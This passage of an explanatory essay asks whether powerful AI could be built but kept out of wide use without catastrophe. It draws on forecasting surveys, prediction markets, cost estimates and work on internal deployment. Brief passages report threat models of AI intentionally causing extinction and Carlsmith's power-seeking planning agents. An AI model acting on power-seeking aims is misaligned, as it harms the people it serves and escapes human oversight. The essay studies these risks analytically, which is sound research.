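# Powerful AI Developed but Not Widely Deployed: Is It a Plausible Non-Catastrophic Scenario?

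## What would it mean for powerful AI to exist without being widely deployed?

Powerful AI without wide deployment is a possible future in which someone has built an AI system that outperforms people at most cognitive work, but most businesses and households do not use it and no catastrophe has followed. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs and studies forecasting tournaments, presented this future to 22 forecasters as one of eleven ways the period to 2100 could turn out. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes it as a world where powerful AI is not widely used because of "coordinated human decisions, prohibitive costs to deployment, or some other reason". The phrase "some other reason" is open to many interpretations, as are the words "powerful" and "deployed".

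### Powerful AI and transformative AI

Rosenberg and colleagues define powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The definition covers only cognitive work, so a system can meet it without being able to do physical work. For their study, powerful AI would exist once more than 60% of the Clark Center's panel of US economists agreed that AI had passed the 95% mark. Because economists can only vote on what they know about, a system that its owner kept entirely secret would count as never developed under the study's rules. The panel is just a way of settling the forecasts, and the question of deployment concerns the capability itself.

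Transformative AI is AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) traces the term to the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. The term is defined by AI's effect on society, while "powerful AI" is defined by capability, so AI could be powerful without being transformative.

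An AI system could beat specialists at contract law, tax accounting, chip design, radiology and nearly every other desk job, and so be powerful AI by any reading of the 95% test, yet be nowhere near transformative. If an hour of its work cost $20,000 to run, the owner might have only 200 clients, each buying 100 hours a year. That would come to $400 million of work in a world economy of more than $100 trillion, or about four millionths of the total. Even if the work were worth ten times what the clients paid for it, wages, output and employment would hardly change.

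Conversely, Critch and Krueger argue that AI need not reach human-level intelligence to transform the world. Skill at social manipulation, for example, might be enough. They also allow for the possibility that a system becomes transformative only after it has been in use for some time, so the transformation may come years after its release.

### From training to wide use

Developers train a modern AI model by running vast numbers of examples through a network and adjusting the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, called weights, until the output is good. Training takes compute, which engineers measure in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, the first stage of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for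 weeks or months. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Training leaves the developer with a very large file containing the model's weights. Anyone with a copy of that file and enough hardware can run the model without paying to train it again. Running a trained model is called inference. It has a separate cost, which grows with every task.

Training and inference used to be easier to separate. Newer reasoning systems write out intermediate steps before they answer, which takes more compute when they are used. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists several ways to get more capability from a finished model, such as sampling many answers or letting it reason for longer, sometimes with compute comparable to a small training run. The same weights might therefore fall short of the 95% bar with little compute and clear it with more. Whether powerful AI exists would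 then depend partly on how much compute someone is prepared to pay for per task.

Development means training and testing a system until it has the capability in question. Deployment means using it for real tasks, whoever the users are. A system can stop at several points between finished weights and wide use.

| Step | Who can put the system to work | Does the scenario still hold? |
|---|---|---|
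| Trained weights | Nobody yet; the developer is testing | Yes |
| Internal deployment | The developer's own staff | Yes |
| Restricted access | A limited set of approved outside organisations | Yes, while the set stays small |
| General release | Anyone who pays for access or downloads the weights | Yes, if few take it up |
| Wide use | Much of the economy or much of the public | No |

A developer can release a model to the public in two ways. It can keep the weights and sell access through a website or a programming interface, which it can later switch off, or it can publish an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and nobody can recall. Even when a developer only sells access, outsiders can reproduce part of the model's ability through distillation, which means training a smaller "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher".

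In 2025, an experimental OpenAI model solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad at gold-medal level, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, while the company had not released it. This was an early, narrow case of a system stopping near the top of the table. Outsiders could know about the capability but not use it. A panel of economists might one day vote on powerful AI in much the same position.

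### When a few users are enough

Strictly, the scenario ends at the last row of the table, where much of the economy or the public uses the system. But the number of users is a poor guide to consequences, as internal deployment shows most clearly.

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, distinguish internal deployment from development. An internally deployed system, unlike one still in development, is already performing tasks and producing value, but only within the organisation that built it. Staff may give it permissions that no customer would get, such as access to the company's private code or the ability to launch new training runs. Kwon and Casper call internal use "upstream" of external use, because a company that uses its best model for AI research is shaping what it will later offer everyone else, and when. They note that OpenAI aims to have an automated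 AI researcher by March 2028.

It may become normal for powerful AI to exist without being widely deployed. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, expects the most advanced systems to be used first inside the companies that develop them. Some might never be used anywhere else. This forecast is based on incentives, and the paper acknowledges that outsiders know little about how companies use their own systems.

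Suppose 500 researchers at one firm have sole use of a powerful AI, and over five years they use it to develop a much cheaper battery, a dozen new drugs and a better chip. Billions of people use these products, but only the researchers use the AI. By number of users, this is plainly limited deployment, even though the AI may be transformative. Counting users keeps the definition workable, but it means that "not widely deployed" cannot be read as "without much effect".

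Lawmakers have also not settled whether internal use counts as deployment. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats it as an open question whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal deployment. Kwon and Casper find that some wording in the Act suggests it applies when a company puts a system into service for its own use, but that the Act exempts systems that serve only scientific research. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, addresses internal use but leaves key terms such as "extensively" undefined. A bill before the US Congress would allow enforcement only after external release. The same system could therefore count as in use under one law but not another.

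### Four reasons a system might stay out of wide use

The forecasters' question listed coordinated decisions and cost, and grouped every other cause under "some other reason". Two of those other causes should be considered separately because they work quite differently.

The first of the four is an agreement among several actors, such as governments or rival companies, not to release systems above some level of capability. A single developer may also decide to hold back, which it might do because it fears misuse or because it stands to gain. Stix and colleagues argue that companies may increasingly cut back outside access to keep their best tools from competitors. Both the agreement and the single developer's decision are forms of withholding, which means choosing not to widely deploy a system that exists and could be deployed.

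High running costs can limit deployment without anyone deciding to restrict it. The system is for sale, but for most tasks a human is cheaper. In slow adoption, the price is reasonable, but hospitals, banks or ministries still don't buy the system because of liability rules, old software, staff who distrust it, or a procurement process that takes four years.

The reason powerful AI isn't widely deployed determines what would have to change for it to spread. An agreement not to deploy it fails when one party defects or a non-signatory catches up. If a single company is holding back, its board can reverse that decision, and its restraint stops mattering once a competitor sells something equivalent. If the barrier is high running costs, better chips and leaner models will lower them regardless of anyone's intentions. If the barrier is slow adoption, the AI spreads one organisation at a time.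 A single probability for the whole scenario therefore combines situations that could last for very different lengths of time and that call for different evidence.

In practice, the causes of limited deployment will overlap. A firm that serves only 50 clients because it is short of chips may well describe this as caution, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether that was the real reason. High costs also make restraint easier, since a company gives up little by withholding a product that few could afford.

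### Neither a ban nor a launch delay

A ban on building powerful AI leads to a different future. The 2023 survey covered that future in a separate entry, in which nobody develops powerful AI by 2100, for whatever reason. The same study asked about enforced international agreements to pause AI research and development for at least six months, which also concern building. Unlike a successful ban, the scenario here leaves weights that could be stolen, leaked or sold, and somebody has to keep them unused, or little used, year after year.

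The other extreme is the ordinary wait before a launch. Every commercial model spends some time trained but unreleased while its developer tests it, adds safeguards and builds a product around it. A gap of some months is normal and doesn't suggest that anything is holding the system back. The survey's wording set no minimum duration, though, so a system that a company finished in 2099 and was still testing at the deadline would literally satisfy it. To be worth arguing about, the scenario has to involve a gap of years, long enough for customers to want the system and for rivals to try to copy it.

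### What "non-catastrophic" excludes

The forecasters saw an entry for undeployed AI that ruled out only extinction. But Rosenberg and colleagues meant the eleven outcomes to be mutually exclusive, and they grouped six of them as bad. Three are routes to human extinction: people use AI to cause it, AI causes it intentionally, or it happens by accident. In the fourth, AI or people using it cause the world's population to fall below half its 2023 level. In the other two, median human well-being drops below 4 out of 10, either because people use AI to do great harm or because AI lowers well-being without anyone directing it to. A non-catastrophic outcome avoids all six.

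The extinction measure counts biological descendants of the people alive in 2022 as human, and it does not treat a world where everyone had chosen to become a digital being as a catastrophe. Well-being is the average score that people in the median country give their own lives on the World Happiness Report's scale. For 2020–2022 that country was Bolivia, at 5.684, so the threshold corresponds to a fall of about 1.7 points in the median country's score.

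The two low-well-being entries concern AI that has been "developed and deployed", while the scenario concerns AI that is "not widely deployed". A police state that used a powerful system only for surveillance could arguably fit either description. If this lowered well-being below 4, it makes sense to call it a catastrophe, even if only a few officials had access to the system.

These thresholds are low. The world had about eight billion people in 2023, so a disaster that killed three billion would still leave the population above half. A median country at 4.1 also passes, although roughly half of all countries would then be at that level or worse, and the ranking gives Iceland the same weight as India. None of the thresholds measures who holds power. A small group with sole control of powerful AI could govern everyone else without their consent, keep them tolerably content at 5 out of 10,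 and still meet every threshold. The thresholds also don't count benefits that never arrive. If an idle system could have found a cure for a disease that kills half a million people a year, those continuing deaths would not make the outcome catastrophic by this definition.

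## How likely do forecasters think this outcome is?

The most direct estimates come from the 2023 study that gave the scenario its wording. The median estimate that powerful AI would be developed but not widely deployed by 2100 was 20.4% among forecasters who doubted that AI would cause a catastrophe and 4% among those who feared it would. Both figures include worlds in which powerful AI arrives in the 2090s and hasn't had time to spread, so neither is a forecast of lasting restraint.

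### The 2023 study

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a large tournament in which AI specialists rated extinction by AI far more likely than superforecasters did. Superforecasters are generalists whose forecasts in past tournaments were unusually accurate. Neither side persuaded the other. Rosenberg and colleagues then brought together a smaller group for an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

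They recruited 11 "skeptics" (nine superforecasters and two specialists) and 11 "concerned" participants, all specialists. The concerned participants were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. For eight weeks the participants read background material, wrote forecasts and argued in a forum and on video calls. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

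Their views on the main question, whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, hardly converged. The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The Institute published the results in March 2024. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), published in the journal *Risk Analysis*, later presented the project as an exploration of the limits of adversarial collaboration.

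The figures for undeployed AI come from a side survey that one participant suggested. The entry begins "Powerful AI is developed but not widely deployed", lists the possible causes and ends "It does not cause extinction." Participants gave a probability to each of eleven outcomes, on the assumption that nothing other than AI wipes out humanity first. These were the medians:

| Outcome by 2100 | Skeptics | Concerned |
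|---|---|---|
| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| AI causes extinction intentionally | 0.02% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction by accident | 0.01% | 3% |
| AI, or people using it, cut the population by more than half | 1% | 5% |
| AI deployed, well-being above 8 out of 10 | 13.5% | 38% |
| AI deployed, well-being between 4 and 8 | 25.5% | 10% |
| AI deployed, well-being below 4 through deliberate misuse | 4% | 2% |
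| AI deployed, well-being below 4 without human intent | 2.5% | 1% |
| **AI developed but not widely deployed** | **20.4%** | **4%** |
| Powerful AI never developed | 10% | 12% |
| Other | 1% | 4% |

The skeptics considered powerful AI that few people use the second most likely future on the list, behind only widely used AI with middling well-being. They thought it twice as likely as powerful AI never arriving. Their median for all the catastrophic outcomes combined was 7.6%, just over a third of what they gave this outcome. The concerned group gave 35% to the catastrophic outcomes and 4% to limited deployment.

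Rosenberg and colleagues asked about later dates only for the catastrophes, so nobody forecast whether powerful AI would still not be widely used in 2150 or 2200. The skeptics gave the catastrophes a 12% chance of happening between 2100 and 2200 and a further 20% chance by 3023, while the concerned group gave 3% and 1%.

### What eleven answers can show

The skeptics' median of 20.4% is the sixth-highest of eleven answers, so it is one person's number, and the other skeptics may have answered very differently. The appendix doesn't list individual answers, but it marks the cases where one group's median falls within the middle half of the other group's answers. The concerned group's median of 4% falls within the skeptics' middle half, so at least a quarter of the skeptics, or about three people, must have answered 4% or less. The skeptics' median lies outside the concerned group's middle half.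 So the skeptics disagreed a good deal among themselves, while most of the concerned group thought the outcome unlikely.

If the 11 skeptics were a random sample from a large population of similar forecasters, the range from their third-lowest answer to their third-highest would contain that population's median about 93% of the time. The third-lowest answer was 4% or less, so the typical skeptic could be as doubtful as the concerned group. The sample also wasn't random, because the Institute picked people who strongly disagreed about catastrophe. The two medians are therefore better evidence of what two schools of thought find plausible than of what forecasters in general believe.

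We also have little reason to think that anyone is good at this kind of forecast. Rosenberg and colleagues note that most evidence of forecasting skill comes from geopolitical questions that resolve within two years. In one comparison of superforecasters with other participants, questions stayed open for an average of 214 days, whereas a forecast made in 2023 about 2100 looks 77 years ahead. Participants often described their own numbers as extremely speculative.

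Such numbers can be unstable, as another result from the project shows. Participants considered what they would conclude if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. After about ten minutes of thought, the concerned group treated these events as one of the strongest reasons for alarm. After an hour, the median concerned participant said the same events would lower the risk of an existential catastrophe.

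### Why the skeptics gave it more weight

Much of the skeptics' case was that people would be slow to adopt AI. One skeptic, called Blake in the study, argued that people keep wrongly predicting the end of old technologies because they underestimate how attached users are to them and overlook "generational resistance to change". Another, Ash, said that adopting a completely new function takes longer than people tend to think. Quentin, from the concerned side, called the delay in fitting AI into the economy the skeptics' most interesting and helpful point.

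Skeptics also doubted that a system that passed the 95% mark would be as useful as that figure implies. Self-driving cars can handle most of a journey but still need a person for the rest, and the remaining 5% of cognitive work might include many of the tasks that matter most. Physical skill could also lag, because some things that are easy for people, such as walking or handling objects, are hard for machines, even those that beat people at chess. This is known as Moravec's paradox. A system that can't do physical work and fails at many cognitive tasks could meet the definition of powerful AI and still attract fewer buyers than its test scores suggest.

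Deliberate restraint could also limit deployment. Skeptics argued that social and political systems would adjust once AI started to do harm, and one of them, James, compared this reaction to an immune system. One skeptic expected progress to stagnate as regulators restricted open-source work. But another moved the other way during the project, because AI tools may become so useful that people can't live without them, making it less likely that anyone keeps them out of risky settings. This is probably the best argument against expecting AI to be withheld, and it came from the group more inclined to expect limited deployment.

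The concerned group rejected both causes named in the survey entry, cost and coordination. A participant called Xander thought that human-level AI could run much more cheaply than today's research workforce. On coordination, Riley argued that a company will accept a small chance of causing a catastrophe for a much larger chance of great wealth, since it keeps the profit while everyone shares the risk. Riley also said that regulation usually arrives years after the first problems, and cited nuclear weapons and climate change as cases where global efforts had fallen short.

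The concerned group's 4% may also reflect its fear of catastrophe. The survey's outcomes are mutually exclusive, so a world in which a little-used system kills everyone counts as extinction, not limited deployment. People who expect AI to be dangerous therefore have less probability left for every harmless outcome. A rough check is to compare the groups on only the three outcomes where powerful AI exists and no catastrophe follows. Limited deployment makes up about a third of the skeptics' total for these outcomes (20.4 out of 59.4 points) and about 8% of the concerned group's (4 out of 52). The gap between the groups shrinks only from a factor of five to a little over four, so fear of catastrophe explains a small part of it. Mostly, the concerned group thought that if powerful AI turned out to be safe, people would use it widely and live well.

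The skeptics' other forecasts are consistent with slow or limited use. Although they gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, they saw only a 2% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. The concerned group's median was 43%, and the two groups' answers didn't overlap. The median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450 among the skeptics and 2045 in the concerned group. Three of the 11 skeptics answered "never".

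*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project, lists as an open question why centuries would pass between AI that outperforms people at most cognitive work and AI that runs the world. Rosenberg and colleagues offered a preliminary answer based on written comments and follow-up calls with three skeptics. The explanations they heard included limited deployment, the tasks still left to humans, AI's lack of physical skill and a shortage of training data.

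### The share of worlds with powerful AI

These percentages cover all possible futures, including those in which nobody builds powerful AI. To judge whether limited deployment is plausible, it is more useful to know how likely it is if powerful AI is built. The simplest way to estimate this is to divide the medians. The skeptics gave 20.4% to limited deployment and 90% to powerful AI arriving, which makes about 23%. For the concerned group, 4% divided by 88% is about 4.5%.

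These shares are uncertain because the two medians used to calculate each one may come from different people. A single person's probabilities for the eleven outcomes should add up to 100%, but the skeptics' medians add up to only 78%, and the concerned group's to 91.5%. It would be just as reasonable to divide by the sum of the skeptics' medians for the nine outcomes in which powerful AI definitely exists, which is 67%. Limited deployment's share would then be 30% instead of 23%.

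Three invented forecasters show how this happens:

| Forecaster | Limited deployment | Powerful AI never built | Share of worlds with powerful AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 60% | 50% |
| B | 5% | 10% | 6% |
| C | 30% | 5% | 32% |
| Median | 20% | 10% | 32% |

Dividing the medians gives 20% out of 90%, or 22%, but the median of the three forecasters' own shares is 32%. Forecaster A thinks powerful AI will probably never exist but that, if it does, it has an even chance of staying out of wide use. Dividing the medians doesn't reflect this view, because it divides A's 20% by B's much higher estimate, 90%, that powerful AI will arrive.

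The published medians set a lower limit on these shares, because each share is a forecaster's original probability divided by a number no greater than one. The median share was therefore at least 20.4% among skeptics and at least 4% among concerned participants. The medians set no useful upper limit, so a precise figure would require the individual answers.

### Arriving too late to spread

The survey entry describes the world at one date. If a company finishes a powerful system in 2096 and most of the economy is using it by 2103, then in 2100 powerful AI is developed but not widely deployed, even though nobody has withheld it and it may be spreading unusually fast.

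To estimate the size of this effect, suppose that powerful AI arrives between 2030 and 2100, with every year equally likely, and that wide use follows seven years later. If it arrives after 2093, it won't be in wide use by 2100. Those last seven years are a tenth of the 70-year period, so a tenth of the worlds with powerful AI would count as limited deployment in 2100. If the delay varies between worlds, this share depends only on the average delay, as long as no delay exceeds 70 years and the delay doesn't depend on the arrival date.

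The result changes if arrival is more likely in some decades than in others. In the table below, "mostly early" means a three-quarters chance that powerful AI arrives before 2065, and "mostly late" means a three-quarters chance that it arrives after. Within each half of the period, every year is equally likely.

| Time from arrival to wide use | Mostly early | Even | Mostly late |
|---|---|---|---|
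| 3 years | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| 7 years | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| 15 years | 11% | 21% | 32% |

Late arrival could account for the skeptics' entire estimate. If powerful AI has a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, arrival dates are evenly spread, and wide use takes an average of 16 more years, there is about a 20.6% chance that powerful AI will exist but not yet be widely used in 2100. Sixteen years isn't an extreme assumption for people who stressed how slowly technologies spread. Under the same calculation, a delay of a little over three years gives the concerned group's 4%.

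This means the 20.4% is compatible with no lasting restraint. It doesn't show that the skeptics were thinking of late arrival, because the survey asked whether powerful AI would arrive by 2100, not when, and some skeptics clearly had cost or collective decisions in mind.

The single date also leaves out cases that should count. Suppose a company builds powerful AI in 2045, keeps it to itself for 40 years and starts selling it to everyone in 2085. A forecaster who expected this would have put it under wide deployment, because the AI is in wide use by 2100. A better survey question would be whether powerful AI will go at least 10 or 20 years without wide use, whenever those years fall.

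### Carlsmith's estimate of the incentives

If the incentives to use powerful AI are strong, an owner who withholds it gives up a lot, and rivals have good reason to step in. Carlsmith (2021) estimated the likelihood of similar incentives in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, as part of a longer argument about catastrophe by 2070. He gave a 65% chance that certain advanced systems would become possible and affordable by that year and, if they did, an 80% chance that there would be strong incentives to build them.

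Carlsmith had in mind agents that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These agents make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and they understand the world well enough to work out how gaining or losing power would affect those plans. This description overlaps only partly with that of powerful AI. An agent could meet Carlsmith's description by excelling in only a few fields, far short of 95%, and a system could in principle pass the 95% mark without planning anything.

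Carlsmith's main reason for the 80% was that planning is useful. Selling a product, running an experiment and winning an election all involve choosing actions for their likely results, often with little room for trial and error, so a system that can't plan will be of limited help. He thought that training a general planner and then adapting it might be the cheapest way to automate many different jobs, especially those with little training data. He also thought planning might emerge in systems trained for something else, such as predicting text.

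He counts all three as incentives, even when nobody wants an agent for its own sake. He compares this to furniture making, where if people will pay well for tables and the cheapest tables are made of flammable wood, there is an incentive to make flammable tables.

The other 20% mostly reflects Carlsmith's doubt that so many tasks need an agent, so it isn't an estimate of the chance that developers hold back. Collections of specialised systems might do the work instead, in which case AI would still be in wide use. He assumes there will be strong incentives to automate advanced capabilities of some kind.

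The 80% also leaves open whether these systems would be deployed. In his introduction, Carlsmith mentions incentives to "build and deploy" them, but when he assigns the probability he mentions only building. A government might have strong reasons to build a system for planning military operations and to keep it from the public. Even when the incentive to deploy is strong, a law or fear of an accident can prevent deployment. Carlsmith says that the risks, or concern for the agents' welfare, might push developers towards other kinds of AI.

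Carlsmith's argument about competition is a stronger reason to doubt lasting restraint than his probability estimate is. He argues that developers differ in how cautious they are, and that safety measures that raise costs or reduce performance put careful developers at a disadvantage unless strong coordination protects them. He asks readers to treat his figures as very tentative, and acknowledges that he mostly discusses AI risk with people who worry about it.

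### A market on why things might go well

On Manifold, a prediction site that uses play money, traders buy and sell shares in possible answers to a question. The price of each answer serves as the crowd's estimate of its probability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, wrote the possible answers for *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, a market on what the reason for that outcome would be. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can match people across most intellectual work.

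In a copy of the market from March 2026, the leading answer, at 17%, was that a simple method just works, such as training an AI on human writing and then rewarding it for being nice. Traders gave 15% to the possibility that making AI safe is easier than Yudkowsky expects, and 13% to the possibility that AI systems can do the necessary safety research themselves. They gave 7% to worldwide coordination that prevents the creation of powerful AGI until humanity has found a safer path, such as enhancing human intelligence, and 5% to a delay long enough for researchers to solve the safety problem first.

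The market had no option for someone building AGI and then withholding it. Both options about delay concerned the creation of AGI, so the 7% for worldwide prevention is an estimate for a different scenario. A trader who expected AGI to be built but withheld would have had to buy the catch-all answer, that something wonderful happens which no listed option describes well. That answer stood at 8%, which also covered every other unlisted scenario.

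"Okay" is also a stricter standard than "non-catastrophic". Yudkowsky's definition requires that people now alive don't die or suffer another awful fate, and that the future achieves at least 20% of the value that the best use of AI could have brought. If the world left powerful AI permanently unused, everyone might survive, but the outcome could still fall well short of "okay".

The market is weak evidence even for the options it lists. New users get 1,000 units of play money, so they lose no real money on a bad bet. The market runs until 2200, so hardly anyone trading today will see it settle, and nobody could settle it if AI killed everyone. The practical way to profit is to guess which answers other traders will favor next month, so the prices reflect current opinion on the site more than the likelihood of distant outcomes.

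### How the list of options affects the answer

Yudkowsky warns alongside the market that people tend to give an outcome more probability when someone divides it into many separate stories. He had divided "okay" into about 15. One option, which traders had at 3%, is a joke that reality will be very impressed by such a list and allocate more probability accordingly.

The same problem affects the 2023 survey. Rosenberg and colleagues divided wide deployment into four outcomes by its effect on well-being, and extinction into three by its cause, but put every form of limited deployment into one. A forecaster with no opinion who split the probability evenly over the eleven outcomes would have given limited deployment 9%. The skeptics gave it more than twice that and the concerned group less than half, so neither group was evidently just splitting the probability evenly, but their estimates might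 have been different if the survey had listed different outcomes.

The total for limited deployment could well have been higher if the researchers had listed an international agreement, a single company's decision, high running costs and slow adoption as separate entries. If they had left limited deployment off the list, participants would have had to put it under "other", where the medians were 1% and 4%, and many might not have thought of it. Nobody has tested how much the list of options changes the estimates for this question, so for now the difference between 15% and 20% means very little.

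### Newer forecasts are mostly about capability

Since 2023, forecasters have published many estimates of when advanced AI will arrive, but we can't infer from an arrival date whether anyone will be using it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, distinguishes technical capability from operational deployment and from the transformation of society. It attributes part of the disagreement among forecasters to confusion between these three.

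A question on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, asks when the first general AI system will be devised, tested and publicly announced. An announcement could resolve the question even if the developer never let anyone else use the system. Carlsmith reports that in April 2021 the site's median forecast for a publicly known AGI was 2038. Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus forecasts for capability thresholds like this one have since moved to around 2030.

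Surveys by the research group AI Impacts seem at first to separate capability from use. In its 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the "full automation of labor". Sarma and colleagues say that the later date requires economic deployment as well as capability. On that reading, the 69-year gap would look like a forecast of very slow adoption.

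That reading is wrong. AI Impacts defines full automation as the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, and it tells respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption. Both dates are therefore about what machines will be able to do. The researchers gave a much later date for all occupations than for all tasks, although the two are close to the same thing. Sarma and colleagues themselves note that changes of wording within a single definition can move the answers by ten to 15 years. (Large language models wrote most of the first draft of their review, and human researchers checked and revised it.)

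Capability forecasts have one use here, because the earlier powerful AI is expected, the less likely it is to arrive too late to be widely deployed by 2100. If powerful AI has a 50% chance of existing by 2047, the other 50% is spread evenly over the years to 2100, and the seven-year delay still applies, then late arrival accounts for about 7% of the worlds with powerful AI, down from 10%. The figure is lower still if some of the remaining probability falls after 2100.

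A system that exists in 2035 would have to stay out of wide use for 65 years to count as limited deployment in 2100. A forecaster who has moved their arrival dates earlier since 2023, and changed no other view, should therefore give limited deployment a lower probability today. Any higher probability has to depend on lasting obstacles. High running costs are one possible obstacle, which Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders have tried to forecast directly. Deliberate restraint is another, but early arrival makes it harder to sustain because each additional year is another chance for it to end.

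## Could cost or slow adoption keep powerful AI out of wide use?

High running costs and slow adoption would probably delay the wide use of powerful AI by years, perhaps more than a decade, but neither looks able to prevent it. The first system to pass the 95% mark may well cost more per hour than the people it could replace. But the price of a given level of AI capability has been falling several-fold a year on most measures, so only an enormous cost gap would last long. Slow adoption would probably cause the longer delay, because organisations change more slowly than prices.

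### The case for lasting high costs

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) made the most detailed case that human-level AI would be too expensive for general use. Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders, who trained as a semiconductor physicist, worked at OpenAI. They were answering an Open Philanthropy contest question about whether AI would be able to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less by 2043. They estimated a 0.4% chance by multiplying the probabilities of ten steps, from inventing the algorithms to avoiding a major war.

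Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered low running costs the least likely step in their forecast. They gave a 16% chance that the AI could do an hour of human work for less than $25, assuming that researchers had already found the algorithms and a way to train them faster than people learn.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders started from the human brain. An earlier estimate by the researcher Ajeya Cotra counted about 10¹⁵ synapses, each firing about once a second, and treated each firing as one operation, which gives 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. They thought this was far too low. In one experiment, scientists needed an artificial network of about 1,000 units to imitate a single real neuron, which suggests multiplying the estimate by about 1,000. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied by another 100 because a neuron also computes while silent and can fire up to 100 times a second. This gave them 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP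 per second.

They then estimated the cost of that computation. An Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, could do about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, and they assumed it rented for $2.50 an hour. Matching a brain would take between 100,000 and a million of these chips, which would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour. Costs would have to fall about 100,000-fold to bring the whole range down to $25 an hour or less.

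They didn't expect chips to do this alone. Computation per dollar had been improving by about 27% a year, which would give a gain of roughly 38-fold over 15 years, and chip makers themselves expected progress to slow. Electricity was a harder problem. A million H100s would use about $100,000 of power an hour, and physics limits how little energy a transistor can switch with. Cheap AI would therefore have to need far less computation than a brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had no way of knowing whether it would, so they spread their probability evenly over ten possibilities, from 10¹⁶ FLOP per second or less to 10²⁵ or more. The 16% can be rebuilt from their figures:

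| Computation needed (FLOP per second) | Chance of this need | Improvement in chips needed | Chance of that improvement by 2043 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ or less | 10% | 10-fold | 98% | 9.8 points |
| 10¹⁷ | 10% | 100-fold | 48% | 4.8 points |
| 10¹⁸ | 10% | 1,000-fold | 8% | 0.8 points |
| 10¹⁹ | 10% | 10,000-fold | 2% | 0.2 points |
| 10²⁰ or more | 60% | over 10,000-fold | about 0% | 0 points |
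| **Total** | **100%** | | | **15.6 points** |

Nearly two-thirds of the total comes from the top row. The total is also sensitive to rounding. Chips ten times worse than the table requires would bring the cost to exactly $25, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders counted as a failure. Counting it as a success would raise the total to about 26%.

One outcome that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders said would fall short of the contest's definition is very close to this scenario. In it, AI as intelligent as people advises governments and writes best-selling books but takes an outsized amount of computing to run. The remaining 84% isn't the probability of that outcome, though, because an AI that cost $60 an hour would fail their test and still be cheaper than many lawyers and engineers. They also thought that AI meeting the full definition was rather likely by 2100, so even they were forecasting a delay.

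### What has changed since 2023

Chips have improved at roughly the assumed rate. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) uses a figure of about 30% a year for hardware improvement. The evidence on how much computation useful AI needs has changed much more.

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, University of Oxford researcher Toby Ord worked out what it costs to have an AI agent do an hour of a software engineer's work. He used a chart from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. At the task length where each agent was most economical, the cost ranged from $0.40 to $40 for each hour of human work, compared with $120 for a human engineer. At Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's chip prices, $40 an hour buys about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, less than a thousandth of their estimate for the brain.

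These agents weren't powerful AI. They did one kind of work, and the chart counts an agent as able to do tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time. A system that can do nearly every desk job might need far more computation. But it no longer seems reasonable to assign a 60% probability to needs of 10²⁰ or more. If we split the probability evenly between the top three rows of the table, the same method gives 51% instead of 16%. If we split it between only the top two, it gives 73%.

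Algorithms have also improved faster than chips. Excluding the effects of cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the cost of reaching a given test score about threefold a year. Five years at that pace would cut it 243-fold, more than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected from 15 years of better chips.

### One training run's hardware can run many copies

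The main reply to the argument from cost is that training a model takes so much computation that anyone with the hardware to do it can also run a great many copies of the model.

For example, suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 100 days. That is 8.64 million seconds, so the hardware sustains about 5.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. Suppose the model uses 10¹² of its weights to produce each token, or word fragment, with about two operations per weight. A copy that writes 100 tokens a second then needs 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so the same hardware could run about 290,000 copies, before any losses. At $2.50 an hour per H100, the hardware would cost about $145,000 an hour, or 50 cents an hour per copy.

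The developer probably has more hardware than this. Jean-Stanislas Denain and Cheryl Wu of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, reported in March 2026 that final training runs account for only a minority of what AI companies spend on compute for research and development.

However, a copy isn't necessarily worth one human worker. Long reasoning and repeated attempts at a task both use computation, and chips tend to work less efficiently when they generate text than when they train a model. Each row in the table below adds an assumption to the rows above it.

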